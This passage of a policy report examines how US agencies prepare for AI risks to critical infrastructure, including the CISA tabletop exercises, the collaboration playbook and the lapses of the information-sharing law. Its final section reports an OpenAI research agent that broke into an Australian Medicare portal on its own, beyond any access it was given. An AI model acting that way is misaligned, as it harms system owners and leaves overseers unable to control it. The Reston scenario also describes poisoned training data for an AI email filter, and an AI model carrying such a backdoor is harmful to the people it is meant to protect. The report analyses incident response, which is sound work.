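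Federal officials were still making Einstein's point about basic security practice in September 2026. Starks (2026), in *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, quoted Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as saying that AI had "dragged to the surface" decades-old problems. Geller (2026), in *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, reported a similar message from Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division. Bilnoski expected future attacks to be stopped by "the same things that would have prevented the attacks of yesterday", such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

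Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, said that organizations could no longer patch their systems once a quarter and had to do so continuously, giving priority to the greatest risks (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). That is hard for a small water utility, which may have to test each patch before installing it on equipment that runs all day. Measures such as multifactor authentication and limits on access are especially valuable because they can block or contain an attack before a patch is available.

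Bilnoski's confidence is based on FBI investigations of past attacks, including some that involved AI, so it is weaker evidence about the models attackers will have next. AISI's tests don't settle that question either. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

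## AI risks to infrastructure and the rehearsals for an AI incident

AI could help attackers in other ways besides finding software flaws, and it might also harm infrastructure without an attacker. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines for infrastructure operators that divided the risks into three kinds. CISA led the work for the department, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

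### Three kinds of risk

Attacks that use AI can be physical or digital. An attacker might, for instance, have a model write hundreds of personal messages to trick a utility's staff into giving up their passwords.

Attacks on AI systems target models that infrastructure depends on. If a power company uses AI to spot failing transformers, an attacker could tamper with the data so that the model misses them. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* also lists extracting a model and interrupting its service.

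AI can cause harm without an attack, through failures in its design or use. A model that sets chemical doses at a water plant might work well for years and then set the wrong doses in a flood unlike anything in its training data. DHS counted this kind of brittleness among the risks, along with relying on AI too much or too little.

The advice to operators followed a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They should make AI risk a management responsibility, work out where they use AI and what could go wrong, measure the risks, and then deal with them in order of priority. That last step requires knowing which risks are most serious, but the research behind the guidelines could not show this.

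The research consisted of risk assessments that Executive Order 14110 required from the nine federal agencies with lead roles in protecting infrastructure. In December 2024 GAO compared the 17 assessments with six things that a sound one should do:

| What a sound assessment does | How many of the 17 fully did it |
|---|---|
| Explains its method | 15 |
| Identifies how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identifies the risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
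| Evaluates the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identifies ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Matches those measures to particular risks | 0 |

The agencies had found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and many ways to make them safer. But only one assessment estimated how likely any of the dangers were, so an operator with a small budget could not tell which to tackle first. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on a new technology. GAO also blamed the government's guidance, which had not called for estimates of likelihood. CISA improved its template in August 2024, but the new version still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by the end of March 2025.

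Einstein said the second round of assessments was due in January 2025. President Trump revoked the order before the deadline at the end of the month. There is no public sign that the second round appeared. GAO considered the first round so sensitive that it did not say which sectors had which gaps, so agencies may have submitted some second-round assessments privately.

### The exercise in Reston

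In June 2024 more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, to talk through a hypothetical attack on an AI system. CISA listed Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants, along with several security firms, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran the exercise, and Einstein facilitated it. JCDC.AI, the group that the Roadmap had promised, was to use the results in a playbook for real incidents.

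CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, but the agency has since posted it on its website. In the scenario, a company customizes an AI email filter using poisoned training data, and the filter lets phishing messages through. Staff are then led to a malicious AI model, which leaks company data.

At first, a company in this position would notice only that more phishing was reaching its staff. It would struggle to tell whether the filter was performing badly or someone had attacked it, because the filter would not have crashed and there may be no trace of a break-in. The best evidence may be in the training data, which could have come from another firm. The company would also have to choose between leaving a suspect filter running and switching it off, losing whatever protection it still gave, and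 decide whether to warn the supplier and other customers before it was sure.

Once the malicious model has leaked data, the decisions are more urgent but more familiar. The company must find out who used the model and what they gave it, block access, and decide what to tell customers and regulators. It probably cannot take the model down without help from whoever hosts it. CISA and the FBI would want to know quickly, in case the same model had reached other companies. The company's lawyers might prefer to wait until they knew how much data had leaked.

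CISA wanted to learn how companies would respond to an incident with several stages and what information they and the government would need from each other. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the collaborative, told Axios that the exercise, which involved 50 experts, helped CISA work out whom to contact at each company, and helped the companies do the same. This is useful because looking for the right person can waste hours in a real emergency.

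An attacker is behind both stages of the scenario. Participants did not deal with an AI system that causes harm by itself, although DHS had made such failures a separate category two months earlier.

### The exercise at Scale AI and the playbook

The second exercise took place in September 2024 at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and was set in financial services. CISA used it to test a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure organizations that were adopting AI. The first exercise involved mostly technology companies, security firms and government agencies, so the second included more of the people whom a failure would affect. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists a scenario only for the first exercise, and much less is known about the one used at Scale AI.

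CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, less than a week before Trump returned to office. About 150 specialists had taken part in the two exercises, according to CISA. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that helped develop the text. Easterly credited JCDC.AI with leading the work, without singling out Einstein.

The playbook is for organizations that develop, provide or use AI. CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing* describes the playbook's instructions for reporting newly discovered flaws in products and services, and its checklist for sharing information about an incident or flaw. Partners send this information to a central hub at CISA. The agency combines it with other reports, checks it, adds what it knows from elsewhere and decides whether to take defensive action.

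A company may be willing to tell CISA, but not its competitors, about an attack, so CISA and its partners use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose color labels show how widely recipients may share information. Red limits the information to its direct recipients, while clear allows anyone to publish it.

Einstein gave two reasons for working closely with AI companies. The first was that they are part of critical infrastructure themselves. The US government already counts information technology as a critical sector, and the argument has grown stronger as banks and utilities have come to depend on a few companies' models. The second was that government and industry have to build trust before a crisis. A company that suspects an attack usually has incomplete and embarrassing information, and it is more likely to share this with an official it already knows.

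### Is "information sharing" too broad a goal?

In *Thoughts*, his notes on taking part in one of the exercises, Joseph Lucas praised CISA for running it well and said he was an early supporter of JCDC.AI. But he thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. A cloud provider, a security vendor and a bank have different data and different reasons to share it, and a single group may contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. Lucas suspected that companies already had enough channels and held back because the risks of sharing seemed to outweigh the benefits. He wanted CISA to start by asking which specific problems more openness would solve for each organization.

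The playbook answers part of this criticism. Its checklist replaces a vague request for cooperation with a request for a report on a particular incident, and a company can see beforehand what CISA will do with that report. However, the checklist only helps companies that have already decided to share, and the playbook gives a cloud provider little reason to reveal an attack that might drive away customers. The playbook also asks AI security specialists to identify priority issues and promote "knowledge-sharing", which is about as broad as the goal Lucas criticized.

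Lucas also doubted that an AI security incident was very different from any other. He thought existing procedures in fields such as finance and health care could probably be adapted to the faster pace. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from the usual hack. The Reston scenario gives some support to both views. Security teams have handled phishing and stolen data for decades, but few would know how to check whether someone had poisoned a model's training data.

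### The law that protects companies that share

Fear of lawsuits is one reason a company may stay silent about cyber threats. The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA). The law protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats under its terms, and exempts that information from disclosure requirements.

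The law is in force as of December 5, 2026, but expires on December 11. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress set that date in a stopgap funding bill in September. The law has lapsed twice, for six weeks in October and November 2025 and for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Companies may still share information during a lapse, but the law does not protect new sharing.

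The House of Representatives has included a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in its annual defense bill, but the Senate version has none. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 industry groups had asked for the extension, arguing that AI now lets attackers exploit flaws so quickly that defenders must share information faster too. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new limits on CISA, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration wants the law extended without such conditions.

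It is not clear that the lapses have done much damage. Michael Daniel, who runs an industry group for sharing threat information, said he had not seen much change without a long-term extension. But his members presumably joined because they were willing to share, so his experience is weaker evidence of how the lapses affect a company deciding whether to make its first report.

AI adds another uncertainty because Congress wrote the law before generative AI. The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The address of a server used in an attack clearly qualifies as an indicator, but a record of an AI agent ignoring its instructions might not, particularly if nobody had attacked the agent. GAO reported in November 2026 that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy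 Times.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

OpenAI took part in the Reston exercise and helped develop the playbook. In 2026 it had to report a real incident. That incident is a good test of the playbook, even though the victim was the Australian government.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal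 information or patients' records.

The documents show three separate delays:

| Period | Length | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach in a later review of billions of agent runs |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the Australian agency | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not yet reported it |
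| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff then had to check the claim |

The longest delay was probably in detection, and no information-sharing arrangement could have shortened it. After the exercise, Lucas had argued that defenders gain most by finding intrusions sooner. The playbook applies more directly to the second delay, but every action in it is voluntary, so a company could wait a month without breaking any rule.

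The last delay supports Einstein's argument about building trust early. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and a weekend then passed before they began validating the report. A known contact could have saved several days. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack "unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about its late disclosure. Hollingworth also reported that the hack might have affected three other government systems.

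It is doubtful that the breach would count as an AI incident under the playbook. CISA's working definition covers an unauthorized event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of these systems. Read literally, this requires the affected system to be an AI system or to depend on one. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent breached the portal. Nothing suggests that the portal ran on AI, and nobody had tampered with the agent.

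CISA could read the text differently and argue that the agent's own integrity had failed because it did something nobody had authorized. That would stretch the word, which in computer security normally means that nobody has improperly altered a system or its data. The playbook's instructions for reporting flaws fit better, because the portal had a flaw that its owner needed to fix. OpenAI took much the same approach when it wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". But a flaw report mainly helps the owner repair the flaw, and the more worrying problem was that an agent had broken into a government system during a research task.

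The playbook also excludes risks to human life, health, property and the environment, which CISA treats as matters of AI safety. If an agent broke into a hospital's systems and disrupted treatment, the playbook might help the hospital report the break-in but would not cover the danger to patients. The 2024 guidelines are broader on this point, and an agent that breaks into a system on its own fits reasonably well among the failures in AI design or use that they cover.

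CISA's planned incident-reporting rule, which has been under review at the White House since October 1, might not close the gap either, because it would apply to infrastructure operators. In the Medicare case, the operator didn't know about the breach for almost three months, but the company whose agent had caused it did. A reporting duty would be of little use in such a case unless it also applied to AI developers.

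CISA called the playbook a living document and promised regular updates, so the agency could widen the definition to include harm done by an AI system as well as harm done to one. It is unclear who would do this, because there is no firm public evidence that JCDC.AI is still active. CISA's page on the exercises gives an email address for the group but also describes the playbook as still to come, so the text probably dates from before January 2025.
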